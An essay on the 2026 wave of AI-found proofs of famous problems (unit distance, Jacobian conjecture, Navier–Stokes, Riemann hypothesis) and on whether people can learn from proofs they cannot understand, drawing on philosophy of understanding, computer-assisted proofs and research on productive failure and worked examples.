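Before 2026, mathematicians could usually assume that the solution to a famous problem contained something worth learning. In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech in October, Tao (2026) explains why by describing an era of "proof scarcity", when solutions to open problems were rare and usually took a lot of expertise. Mathematicians built their institutions and incentives around that fact.

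If many able people had failed to solve a problem with known methods, whoever finally solved it had probably found a new method. But there are far more ways to combine known methods than people have time to try. An AI system can try many more of them, so its success may show only that one of the combinations works.

Tao thinks mathematics was unusually exposed to this change. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, even if they disagree about which problems are interesting, and a computer can check a proof. Proofs also need no laboratory, and most of the relevant literature is available digitally. These features suit the way companies train AI systems, so the companies put mathematics ahead of other subjects. Tao calls the result proof abundance, meaning that people without special expertise can increasingly get solutions to open problems. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean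 anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. The count was about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

The abundance of proofs has limits. Tao also says that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous amounts of computing. He concludes that the proxy the medallists described was fairly accurate when proofs were scarce but no longer is. A solution may still contain new ideas, but someone has to read it to find out.

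### Two disproofs

The year's first famous result, in May, was one of the easiest to learn from. It concerned the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, because almost every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair is shared by two points.

A different scale gives more pairs. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so almost every point in a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. If we shrink the grid until that distance is 1, we get about 8*n* pairs. Numbers with more such sums give still more pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement gives many more pairs than these grids do. More exactly, for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* is large enough.

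An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more than *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs, for some fixed δ greater than 0 and infinitely many *n*. A mathematician told Gizmodo that the proof was informal in the usual sense, meaning that someone could turn it into a formal proof if they wanted. Experts could therefore read it and see where the idea came from. Sums of two squares are closely related to how primes factor among the numbers *a* + *b*√−1. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems, which made an unexpected connection between algebraic number theory, which grew out of Kummer's work, and a question about points on a plane. Will Sawin of Princeton soon strengthened the result by showing explicitly that the exponent can be 1.014.

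People have learned much less from the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It is about rules that use polynomials to move every point of a space. For example, one rule moves (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes it. The Jacobian determinant of a rule measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space near each point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule will undo the first. If so, such a rule could not move two points to the same place.

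In July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted on X a rule that Claude had found. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that its determinant is −2 everywhere but it sends three different points to the same place. A calculation is enough to check this, and by the next morning in London someone had also checked it in Lean. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that anyone could confirm the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

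If a person had stumbled on the same rule, everyone would have been just as puzzled about why it exists. But people can usually say why they looked where they did, and Mathew's missing story is partly a record of that search. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Tao was among those who then set out to digest the result.

### Navier–Stokes

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. In September OpenAI released one that was 166 pages long, on the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether, under the equations of fluid flow, the speed of an initially smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can, at least when an outside force pushes the fluid.

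The company also released a formal version, which it verified in only 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates how many hours the same work would have taken people. A rule of thumb for undergraduate textbooks is 40 hours of work per page. If a research page takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours.

The formal proof quickly made people certain of the result, but they found the written argument hard to use. According to a Chinese newspaper article by Hu and Yu (2026), *菲尔兹奖得主质疑AI“剧透”数学的背后*, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, an expert on the problem, thought the argument was obscure and plainly written by a language model. He also regretted that there was no account of how the model and its users had reached the result.

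Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger theorem, that the speed can become infinite even with no outside force. This follow-up might well have come without OpenAI, so it shouldn't be counted simply as something people learned from OpenAI's paper. Buckmaster had posted about his progress with Alpöge a few hours before OpenAI's announcement in September, and they were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. Human mathematicians had therefore found a promising approach before either solution appeared.

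### The Riemann hypothesis and its weaker relative

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this was probably more Lean than people had ever written. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the code also proves a broader version of the hypothesis. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, confirmed that the proof is correct.

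Alpöge did not release a version in ordinary mathematical prose. In his note, he called it "slop" and said it was over 250,000 pages long. He later said that this figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also expects most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary.

The answer surprised almost nobody. Pagel notes that computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for the first 12 trillion relevant zeros. The proof settled a century of theorems that had assumed the hypothesis, and people can benefit from that without understanding the proof. But Pagel believes the code almost certainly contains new links between areas of mathematics, and nobody knows where they are. Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), says "we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

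*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by Tony Zador, gives one rough map of the fields of mathematics that proofs draw on. Zador sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then compared five proofs in Lean, two found with AI and three by people. The steps of the Riemann proof are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than those of any of the other four. When one of its steps uses another, the two belong to different fields 29% of the time, which is also the highest share.

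This only loosely fits the idea that AI is good at connecting distant areas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, assigned the steps to fields automatically, using the names of files and of the results in them. And if most of the proof is unnecessary, a shorter proof may not need some of the links between fields.

People have made much more progress with a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The weaker version is only that their real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI announced a proof of it on 6 October, among 377 results, and within two weeks number theorists had worked out how the proof goes. They had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this one instead brings out hidden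 connections between old ones. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University calls the result's implications "staggering", since most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it.

Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who helped unpack the proof, had pioneered some of its techniques, which probably made it much easier for them to read. This suggests that people will learn most from AI proofs in areas where experts have recently been working on the same problem. That is a reason to worry if AI leads fewer people to work on such problems.

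The full proof was only two weeks old at the beginning of December, so its obscurity doesn't show much yet. Mathematicians do want to understand it. Hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

An answer found by AI can also be enough on its own to reopen a subject that people were wrong to stop exploring. In one case, a system constructed an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. The mathematician Philip Engel told Quanta Magazine that he expects a "little bit of a zoo" as people generalize it.

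### What Go and chess players learned from programs

Board game players have been learning from superhuman programs for much longer than mathematicians have. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many experts but turned out to be excellent. Yates suggests the Riemann proof may be the equivalent moment for mathematics.

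Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. Players made significantly better moves once superhuman programs had appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these novel moves were better than those of earlier years.

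The second finding matters more here because better play alone could come from memorizing the program's moves, and some of it surely did. If people only copied, we might expect them to settle on a few recommended openings and play fewer new moves. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but it would be a strange coincidence if professionals had become more inventive at just that time for an unrelated reason.

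Programs like AlphaGo do not explain their moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract something closer to an idea from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and kept only patterns that were unusual in human games and that a second program could learn from examples.

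In the test, four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the patterns, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. The sample is tiny, and some of the improvement may come from practice with an odd type of puzzle. But these players had very little left to learn from other people, and they apparently learned something from a program that had not been designed to teach.

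Mathematicians have a harder task than Go players. A Go player can use the program to see what happens after a different move in any position, then try the idea in a game that evening. Openings also recur, so even a small lesson is soon useful. Someone facing 17 million lines of code has no similarly easy way to test their understanding. Even in chess, the winning moves were not enough for the grandmasters to learn from, and a research team had to find the concepts and choose the examples.

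### Old ideas, hidden failures and Doğan's question

Many mathematicians suspect that AI solves problems without producing new ideas. In *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, Goedecke (2026) describes the complaint that AI companies win prestige by solving famous problems "the hard way", without advancing the subject. Goedecke is unsure that this is true, and points out that language models have repeatedly done things within months of people saying they never could. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that the AI proofs have given people no insight or understanding.

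That seems too strong. Geometers learned a use for algebraic number theory from the unit distance disproof, and number theorists can now explain the quasi-Riemann proof. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Sahai (2026) says the systems he has worked with produce "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than carry out arguments quickly. Calegari finds "some tremendous ideas" in the papers that OpenAI released in October, though he also says they are atrociously written and some are wrong.

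The complaint is more plausible if it is about a lack of new concepts. Wang Chuanbiao of the Communication University of China told Hu and Yu that many of the AI solutions use tools mathematicians had long known in another field. The clearest lessons so far have been connections of this kind between old ideas. Such connections can be very valuable, but they don't give people a new concept to think with, as ideal numbers did.

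Companies also release very little about what failed. Tao has complained that they refuse to disclose negative results or how they reached their solutions. Without the negative results, it is hard to tell which problems are beyond AI, and so which might still need a new idea. Mathematicians don't publish many failures either, as the history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, but they remember them, warn their students and talk about them over lunch, whereas nobody remembers an AI's failed attempts once a company deletes the logs.

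Anthropic has sometimes been more open. In August its agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,511 theorems in 13 million lines of code, and Anthropic later published passages of the model's reasoning. The theorem was a safe choice for such openness because people had understood Wiles's proof for three decades. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same job, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the achievement, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. People would learn much more from a similar record for the Riemann hypothesis.

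In *AI is turning math into a science* (2026), Elise Cutts compares mathematicians before AI to a telescope and astronomer combined, and argues that AI is separating the two roles. The comparison is partly encouraging, since astronomers learn a great deal from instruments that understand nothing. But astronomers can choose where to point the telescope, and they see the blank images as well as the good ones.

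M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, thinks the Fields medallists were complaining about the wrong thing. In the second of the two responses to their declaration in Proofs and Prompts, he agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But universities have long judged researchers by their lists of papers, and he finds it strange to reward output for decades "and then blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". He wishes 25 of the most influential people in the field had demanded a change in what it rewards.

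More fundamentally, Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them. If it learns to explain them, the obscurity of the 2026 proofs will be a temporary inconvenience.

Tao's account of why AI became so good at proofs gives one reason to expect good explanations to come later. A program can immediately check whether a model's proof is correct, and companies can repeat this millions of times in training, but no program can reliably check whether an explanation has made anything clear to a number theorist. Companies also have less to gain from explanations, since the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make headlines around the world and the first good explanation of it probably wouldn't. Neither reason implies that AI will never explain proofs well.

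Mathematicians already learn from AI. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, among other things, though he finds that they still need considerable supervision. Dong Bin of Peking University told Hu and Yu that learning a technique from another field used to mean finding an expert or spending a long time with the literature, and is now much faster. In both cases, however, the models can draw on explanations that people have already written. Nobody has written one for the Riemann proof, and Alpöge, who had access to Claude, said that he couldn't produce anything readable. Whether a later model can produce a readable explanation will be a fair test of Doğan's suggestion.

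## The difference between having a proof and understanding it

Once the organizations that maintain Lean had confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, anyone could know that the hypothesis is true without reading the code, but the confirmation did not help them understand why. People take knowledge from each other on trust all the time, but if each person has to reach understanding alone, a solution from an AI system may be worth much less to them than it seems.

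### Taking things on trust

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines that faulty wiring has burned down his house and that he tells his young son so. The son now knows what caused the fire, but he does not understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017) quotes this case along with Linda Zagzebski's stronger claim that nobody can give understanding to another person, except in the sense that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions in which a student comes to understand.

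Alison Hills explains the difference in terms of abilities. People who understand something can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and work out what would happen in a similar case. They can also reason from cause to result and from result to cause. Pritchard's son can repeat the words "faulty wiring", but could not say whether a frayed cable next door is dangerous. Hills adds that acquiring an ability usually takes practice, and that hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook.

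Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, made the same point about mathematics. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) quotes his remark that every schoolboy knows the difference between accepting that some statements prove a theorem and seeing "how the elements hang together". Lean's check of the Riemann proof gives people excellent grounds for accepting it but doesn't help them see how its elements fit together.

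Pritchard also thinks that understanding why something is so is always an achievement. According to Carter and Gordon's *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, he uses this to argue that understanding has the special value that philosophers often mistakenly attribute to knowledge. If he is right, part of the value of understanding depends on what people do for themselves. Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* gives a counterexample. Someone comes home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog nibbling on a scrap of it. They understand at once why the pillow is destroyed, without overcoming any difficulty.

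### The case that explanations can pass it on

Boyd agrees that understanding requires grasping connections, and that a speaker cannot give a listener that grasp. But he argues that the listener often has it already. Someone who has seen a few video games can understand how to play Pong from the instruction "move the paddle to hit the square". They already grasp the relevant connections, so they only need to take in the new information. How easy a subject is depends on the listener, and a chess master can understand a new defence from an explanation that would baffle a beginner. On this view, philosophers have underrated explanation because they have mostly considered hard subjects and unprepared listeners, such as a small child whose house has burned down.

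Grimm adds that knowledge needs preparation too. If Carlo tells Robin that phonemes can take variant allophones, Robin learns nothing without knowing what the words mean. Understanding, meanwhile, sometimes needs hardly any effort. Grimm was once waiting at Paddington Station when he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed the train, and everyone on the platform understood why it was late.

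Hazlett argues that explaining is a kind of testimony. When people believe a claim on a speaker's word, their belief depends on the speaker's credibility, and they can refer doubters to the speaker and blame the speaker if the claim is false. He thinks the same can be true of understanding that comes from an explanation.

Hazlett sets mathematical understanding aside, and it does seem different. A student who has followed a short proof no longer depends on the teacher's credibility. If a classmate doubts a step and the student can only reply "ask the teacher", we would say the student hasn't understood it. So Boyd and Grimm seem right that a prepared person can get understanding from someone else, even in mathematics and sometimes very quickly, but mathematical understanding gained this way does not rest on trust.

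### Two proofs about odd numbers

A proof can be easy to follow and still leave people wondering why the theorem is true. Two proofs that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² show this well. When *n* is 4, for example, the sum is 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is 4².

One proof is by induction. We check the claim for *n* = 1, then show that if it holds for some number, it also holds for the next. It holds for 1, because 1 = 1². Now suppose that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and

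*n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)².

So the first *n* + 1 odd numbers add up to (*n* + 1)². The claim therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on.

The other proof is a picture that starts with one dot. Adding three dots in an L-shape around it makes a 2 × 2 square, adding five in a larger L-shape makes a 3 × 3 square, and adding seven makes a 4 × 4 square. Enlarging a square with *n* dots on each side takes *n* dots along one side, *n* along the next, and one for the corner between them. The total is 2*n* + 1, which is always the next odd number.

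Most people get more from the picture than from the induction, although both proofs depend on the same equation and a strict reader could say that the picture is just the induction drawn with dots. To start the induction, someone must already have guessed that the answer is *n*², whereas a child playing with counters could discover it from the squares. The picture also shows clearly why the numbers are odd, since two equal sides need an even number of dots and the corner needs one more.

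The picture is also easier to extend. To enlarge a cube of *n*³ dots in the same way, we add three faces of *n*² dots, three edges of *n* dots and one corner, or 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1 dots. Starting from a single dot, this gives 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between cubes that Gowers worked out as a boy. So 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must be a cube, and it is 64, or 4³. Induction can prove this too, but we first need to know which numbers to add.

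The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that this kind of extension makes a proof explanatory. In his account, an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of the thing the theorem is about. If we change the property and keep the idea of the proof, we get a related theorem, as we did when we replaced the square with a cube.

Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally don't explain why their theorems are true. The usual induction proves that the first n odd numbers add up to n² by checking the case of 1 and showing that each case implies the next. We could instead start by checking that the first five odd numbers add up to 25, then show that each case implies both the next and the one before. If the usual induction explained the theorem, the case of 1 would help explain the case of 5. But the version that starts from 5 would be just as explanatory, so the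 case of 5 would also help explain the case of 1. Two facts can't each explain the other, so Lange concludes that neither version is explanatory.

A critic can reply that 1 is a special place to start, because we reach every other whole number by counting up from it. Lange later suggested that a proof explains a theorem when it traces a striking feature of the result to a similar feature of the set-up. Here the striking feature is that the sums are all squares, and the picture is made of squares from the start. But what strikes people depends partly on who they are. Someone fluent in algebra may see two sides and a corner as soon as they read 2*n* + 1, and learn as much from the induction as others learn from the dots.

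### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* is the best-known defence of understanding as the aim of mathematics. Thurston started by asking how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics" rather than how they prove theorems, because the second question presupposes that progress consists of theorems. He compared that usual view to the mistake people new to computers make when they print out the first 10,000 primes, then find they didn't want the list.

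Thurston used the derivative to show how varied understanding is. A mathematician can think of it as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as a set of rules for manipulating symbols, or as what a curve looks like under an increasingly powerful microscope. He remembered working to absorb each idea separately and then reconcile it with the others. He warned that the differences start to disappear when people translate these ideas into formal definitions.

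For the same reason, he thought papers were a poor way to pass on ideas. Within a subfield, one person can often explain the solution to an important problem to another in minutes, using gestures and drawings. Presenting the same proof in a talk takes an hour, and a paper on it runs to 15 or 20 pages that experts need hours or days to read. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) records that late in life he said mathematics exists only in a living community that "breathes life into ideas both old and new", and the medallists' declaration says nearly the same thing.

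Thurston also had his own work to defend. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained about mathematicians who announce results without complete proofs, citing his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he never fully published the proof in question and that people who quote the essay often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about inferring other people's needs from his own experience.

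Thurston's own account partly supports them. He sent notes on his ideas to about 1,200 people, and many wrote back that the notes were inspiring but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. Most of his readers could not share his understanding until somebody had written out the steps. Careful proofs are therefore one way understanding spreads, even if they are not the purpose of mathematics.

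### The four-color theorem

Computers had raised the same issue long before AI. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colors are enough to color any map so that no two countries that share a border have the same color. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that they are, using more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

Most of their plan is easy to follow. Suppose that some maps need a fifth color, and choose one with as few countries as possible. Every map has at least one country with five neighbors or fewer. If a country in our map has only three neighbors, we can remove it and color the remaining map with four colors, because that map is smaller. Then we put the country back and give it a color that its neighbors don't use. So the map did not need a fifth color, which contradicts our choice. In 1879, Alfred Kempe found a way to recolor the map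 so that this also works for a country with four neighbors. He thought he had dealt with five neighbors too, but Percy Heawood found a mistake 11 years later.

To repair the argument, Appel and Haken replaced the single country that has five neighbors with a list of nearly 2,000 larger groups of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that every map left to consider must contain at least one of these groups. They then used a computer to show that none of the groups can occur in a smallest map that needs five colors. For each group, the computer checked that every coloring of the surrounding ring of countries either extends to the countries inside or can be recolored into one that does. A ring of 14 countries has almost 200,000 essentially different colorings.

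The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey this part of the argument. Until then, he wrote, a mathematician could read through a proof and see that it was correct. He argued that people now had to rely on a machine, so their evidence was partly experimental, and calling this a proof changed what the word meant. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they start to accept "Simon says" as a justification. So he was also worried that mathematicians would rely on testimony, which they had supposedly never needed.

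But mathematicians already relied on colleagues for proofs they had not read, and a person who checks thousands of cases by hand is more likely than a computer to make a mistake. Others also found ways to test the result. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas produced a simpler version with 633 groups and a program that anyone could run. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) reports that mathematicians have similarly come to accept other large computer proofs. The people who produce these proofs now release the code, separate the calculations from the conceptual argument, and supply extra data for checking.

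Thurston thought the controversy over the four color theorem arose because people wanted a proof they could understand as well as the knowledge that the theorem is true, and that it had little to do with doubt. Gonthier's later work supports him to some extent, since it removed almost every reason for doubt without making it any clearer why four colors are enough. People do understand the plan of the proof, but there are too many cases for them to follow.

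### Proofs without the reasoning that used to produce them

In an essay published four days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, De Toffoli and Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A proof in the logical sense is a valid chain of deductions that a machine can check without understanding any of it. A proof in the intelligible sense gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to other experts, connect with what they know and use in further work. In the past the two nearly always came together, because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without first grasping the main ideas, but AI has separated them. De Toffoli and Duede hold that an argument solves a problem only if it is a proof in both senses, so on their view OpenAI had found an answer but not yet a solution.

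They consider it at least as serious a failure when an argument conveys a grand idea without establishing that the result is true. Jaffe and Quinn made this complaint about Thurston. Thomas Hales started a project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, partly because other people could follow the proof but had great trouble checking it.

Defining a "solution" as a proof with both qualities doesn't settle how much either quality is worth. De Toffoli and Duede have some support from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prizes. It says a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem matters because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) draw a similar distinction without redefining solutions. They separate a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value, meaning how well it plays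 the roles that proofs have in mathematical practice.

A formal proof can be readable. In *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, Paulson (2023) describes how he and his colleagues formalized much advanced mathematics in the language Isabelle and tried to make the proofs legible to a mathematician without a computer. At the time, the computer seldom found anything a mathematician would have missed, and they had to spell out many things that people find obvious. Paulson wrote that if software ever found truly deep proofs, we would have to insist on an intelligible justification. Three years later software did find such proofs, and Alpöge released the Riemann proof without an intelligible justification.

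In March 2026, Klowden and Tao predicted that mathematicians would meet more and more cases in which the ability to prove a theorem is "decoupled" from the reasoning that people need to discover and understand a proof. Experienced mathematicians, they write, judge an argument partly by its smell before they check the details. A good argument has a story, and readers can tell which step is crucial and which steps are routine. People usually include some of this without trying, because they are writing down how they think. An AI system trained only to be formally correct could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but from which people learn surprisingly little.

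They also show why people need to understand at least the statement of a theorem. If a program lets the numbers in Fermat's Last Theorem be zero, it can easily give a formal proof that the theorem is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Every step would be correct, and only someone who knew what Fermat meant would notice the problem.

Some of their remarks about AI's limits were out of date within months. They wrote that deep conjectures were still beyond a completely autonomous AI, and that writing a formal proof takes five to ten times as long as writing an ordinary one. By September OpenAI had verified its formal Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day. Their remarks about odorless proofs have held up much better.

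### Nguyen's reply

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind doubts that any of this is cause for alarm. In his response to the medallists, published by Proofs and Prompts, he argues that understanding is selective, since mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and relative, since what people find worth understanding changes over time. On this view, a verified proof from a machine adds to what mathematicians can build on, even if they never read it.

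Thurston's memories of graduate school partly support the point about selectiveness. As a student at Berkeley, he was at first suspicious when he discovered that people cited results without having read all the papers. But when he asked about a result, they could explain it or send him to someone who could. Although no single mathematician understood everything, there was somebody to ask about most results. At the beginning of December 2026, there was nobody to ask about the Riemann proof. That will change if Nguyen's "village" of mathematicians takes on such work.

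His boldest claim is that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury". Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, but GPS now gives anyone their position without expertise, and nobody regrets the loss of the old skill. The comparison works well when people want a theorem in order to use it, as with the many results that had assumed the Riemann hypothesis. But sailors wanted to know where they were, and hardly any cared about longitude for the insight. Engineers also understand GPS very well.

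Nguyen adds that people who believe mathematical truths exist independently of us should welcome machines that find useful ones. They probably should, but the argument covers only useful truths. Tao's remote digit of pi also exists independently of us, and nobody wants it. If an answer has no use, people need another reason to care about it, and mathematicians usually say they hope to understand something.

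### From understanding back to solving

Even if Thurston and the medallists are right that the point of mathematics is human understanding, it does not follow that people have to solve the problems. A child who has seen the nested squares on a blackboard can explain why the odd numbers add up to squares, use the fact, and perhaps extend it to cubes, without having searched for a proof. Students learn nearly all their mathematics from other people's solutions, and so do professors outside their own specialities. Thurston lists learning a way of thinking "from a person or text" among the joys of mathematics, alongside discovery.

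The argument from understanding therefore supports explaining much more directly than it supports solving. This is true even of a version that seems to require each person to do the work themselves. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) describes theorems and proofs as the "residue" of mathematical work and its product as understanding, which "must be rebuilt in each reader". But his examples of rebuilding are writing, seminars and refereeing, all of which can start from a result that somebody else has found. People who care only about understanding should be delighted if an AI system publishes a clear proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

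Good readers of mathematics solve problems as they go. They fill in missing steps, try examples and, as Thurston describes, look for the thoughts between the lines. Understanding therefore takes effort, but a reader with a good text can still skip most of the failed attempts and detours involved in searching for a proof.

Solving a problem still has some importance as a source of explanations. People who found a proof usually had to understand it, so they could normally explain it to others. When an AI finds the solution, explaining it may still be an open problem. Mathematicians who want to know why the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture exists are searching, with false starts, much as people once searched for the counterexample. They may be less willing to do this work if they can no longer hope for credit for the theorem. Thurston came to appreciate this after he proved so much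 about one subject that others left it.

Solvers also learn from failed attempts, but authors could share more of these lessons than they do. Textbooks often include Kempe's flawed proof of the four color theorem, and readers learn from his mistake without making it themselves.

Perhaps the strongest reason to keep solving problems comes from the argument that explanations can pass on understanding. Boyd's slotting in works only if the listener already has the right connections, and in advanced mathematics these take years to form. When Thurston explained his work on three-dimensional spaces, topologists could understand some parts in two minutes that analysts needed an hour's lecture to begin to follow, and the reverse was true of other parts. The two groups had prepared by working on different problems. If people can get that preparation only by trying to solve problems, they will need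 to keep doing so even when AI explains everything well, but not if lectures and worked examples prepare them just as well. Experiments with students can partly test which is true.

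## Whether solving a problem yourself teaches more than being shown the answer

Education researchers have argued for decades over whether students should attempt a new kind of problem before anyone explains how to solve it. Both sides have good experiments, but the experiments involve different students learning different things, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

### Trying first and failing

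The learning scientist Manu Kapur calls his method productive failure. A teacher gives students a problem that requires a concept they haven't been taught. The students, usually in groups, come up with several solutions, nearly all of them inadequate. The teacher then compares these attempts with the standard solution and explains the concept.

In many of the experiments, students learn about variance, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is. A class might be asked which of two footballers scores more consistently. Over five seasons, one scored 6, 12, 12, 12 and 18 goals, and the other 6, 6, 12, 18 and 18. Both average 12. Some students might subtract the lowest score from the highest, but that gives 12 for both players. Others might add up the differences from the average, but the negative differences cancel the positive ones, so both totals are zero. When the teacher squares each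 difference before averaging, the first player gets 14.4 and the second 28.8, and the students can see what the squaring is for. A class that learned the formula first would get the same numbers, but probably wouldn't notice that the simpler methods fail.

In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur published a meta-analysis of 53 studies, pooling 166 comparisons between students who tried problems before the lesson and students who had the lesson first. Those who tried problems first did better on tests of conceptual understanding and of transfer, which means using an idea in an unfamiliar problem. Their average advantage was 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to ahead of about 64% of it. The order made no difference on tests of carrying out a procedure, such as calculating a variance.

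The advantage was larger when the teacher built the lesson on the students' own attempts. It disappeared among children in second to fifth grade, who did slightly better with the lesson first. Sinha and Kapur suggest that young children may not know enough to produce attempts relevant to the concept.

The figure of 0.36 calls for caution. Kapur invented the method, and about three quarters of the comparisons were in mathematics and physics. Only about half of the comparisons assigned students at random, and those followed the productive failure design much less closely than the classroom studies did. In the classroom studies, the two groups could also have different teachers, so the studies that followed the method most closely were mostly the weaker tests of it. Sinha and Kapur also give a higher estimate, 0.87, after allowing for unpublished studies. Such corrections usually lower an estimate,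 and this one relied on the statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

Even at face value, the result doesn't show that people learn best by finding answers, because hardly any students in a productive failure lesson find the answer. They struggle for a while, and then a teacher tells them. A mathematician who spends a week on a problem and then reads an AI system's proof does something quite similar, except that the proof won't explain why the week's attempts failed. The experiments support trying a problem before reading the solution, but they give no reason to refuse to read it.

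### Studying worked examples

In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper published experiments on school students learning to rearrange equations, for instance to find *a* when (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d*. Some students solved one problem after another, while others studied a worked example, with every step written out, and then solved a similar problem. For the equation above, the steps are to multiply both sides by *c*, which gives *a* + *b* = *cd*, and then subtract *b*, which gives *a* = *cd* − *b*. The students with worked examples got through the material much faster. Afterwards they also solved similar problems more quickly and with fewer errors, but they had no clear advantage on problems of a different kind.

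Sweller's explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner solving an equation compares it with the form they want, looks for a step that brings the two closer, and tries to remember what they planned to do next. They may well reach the answer, but they have little attention left for the general pattern. A worked example removes the search, so they can concentrate on why each step follows.

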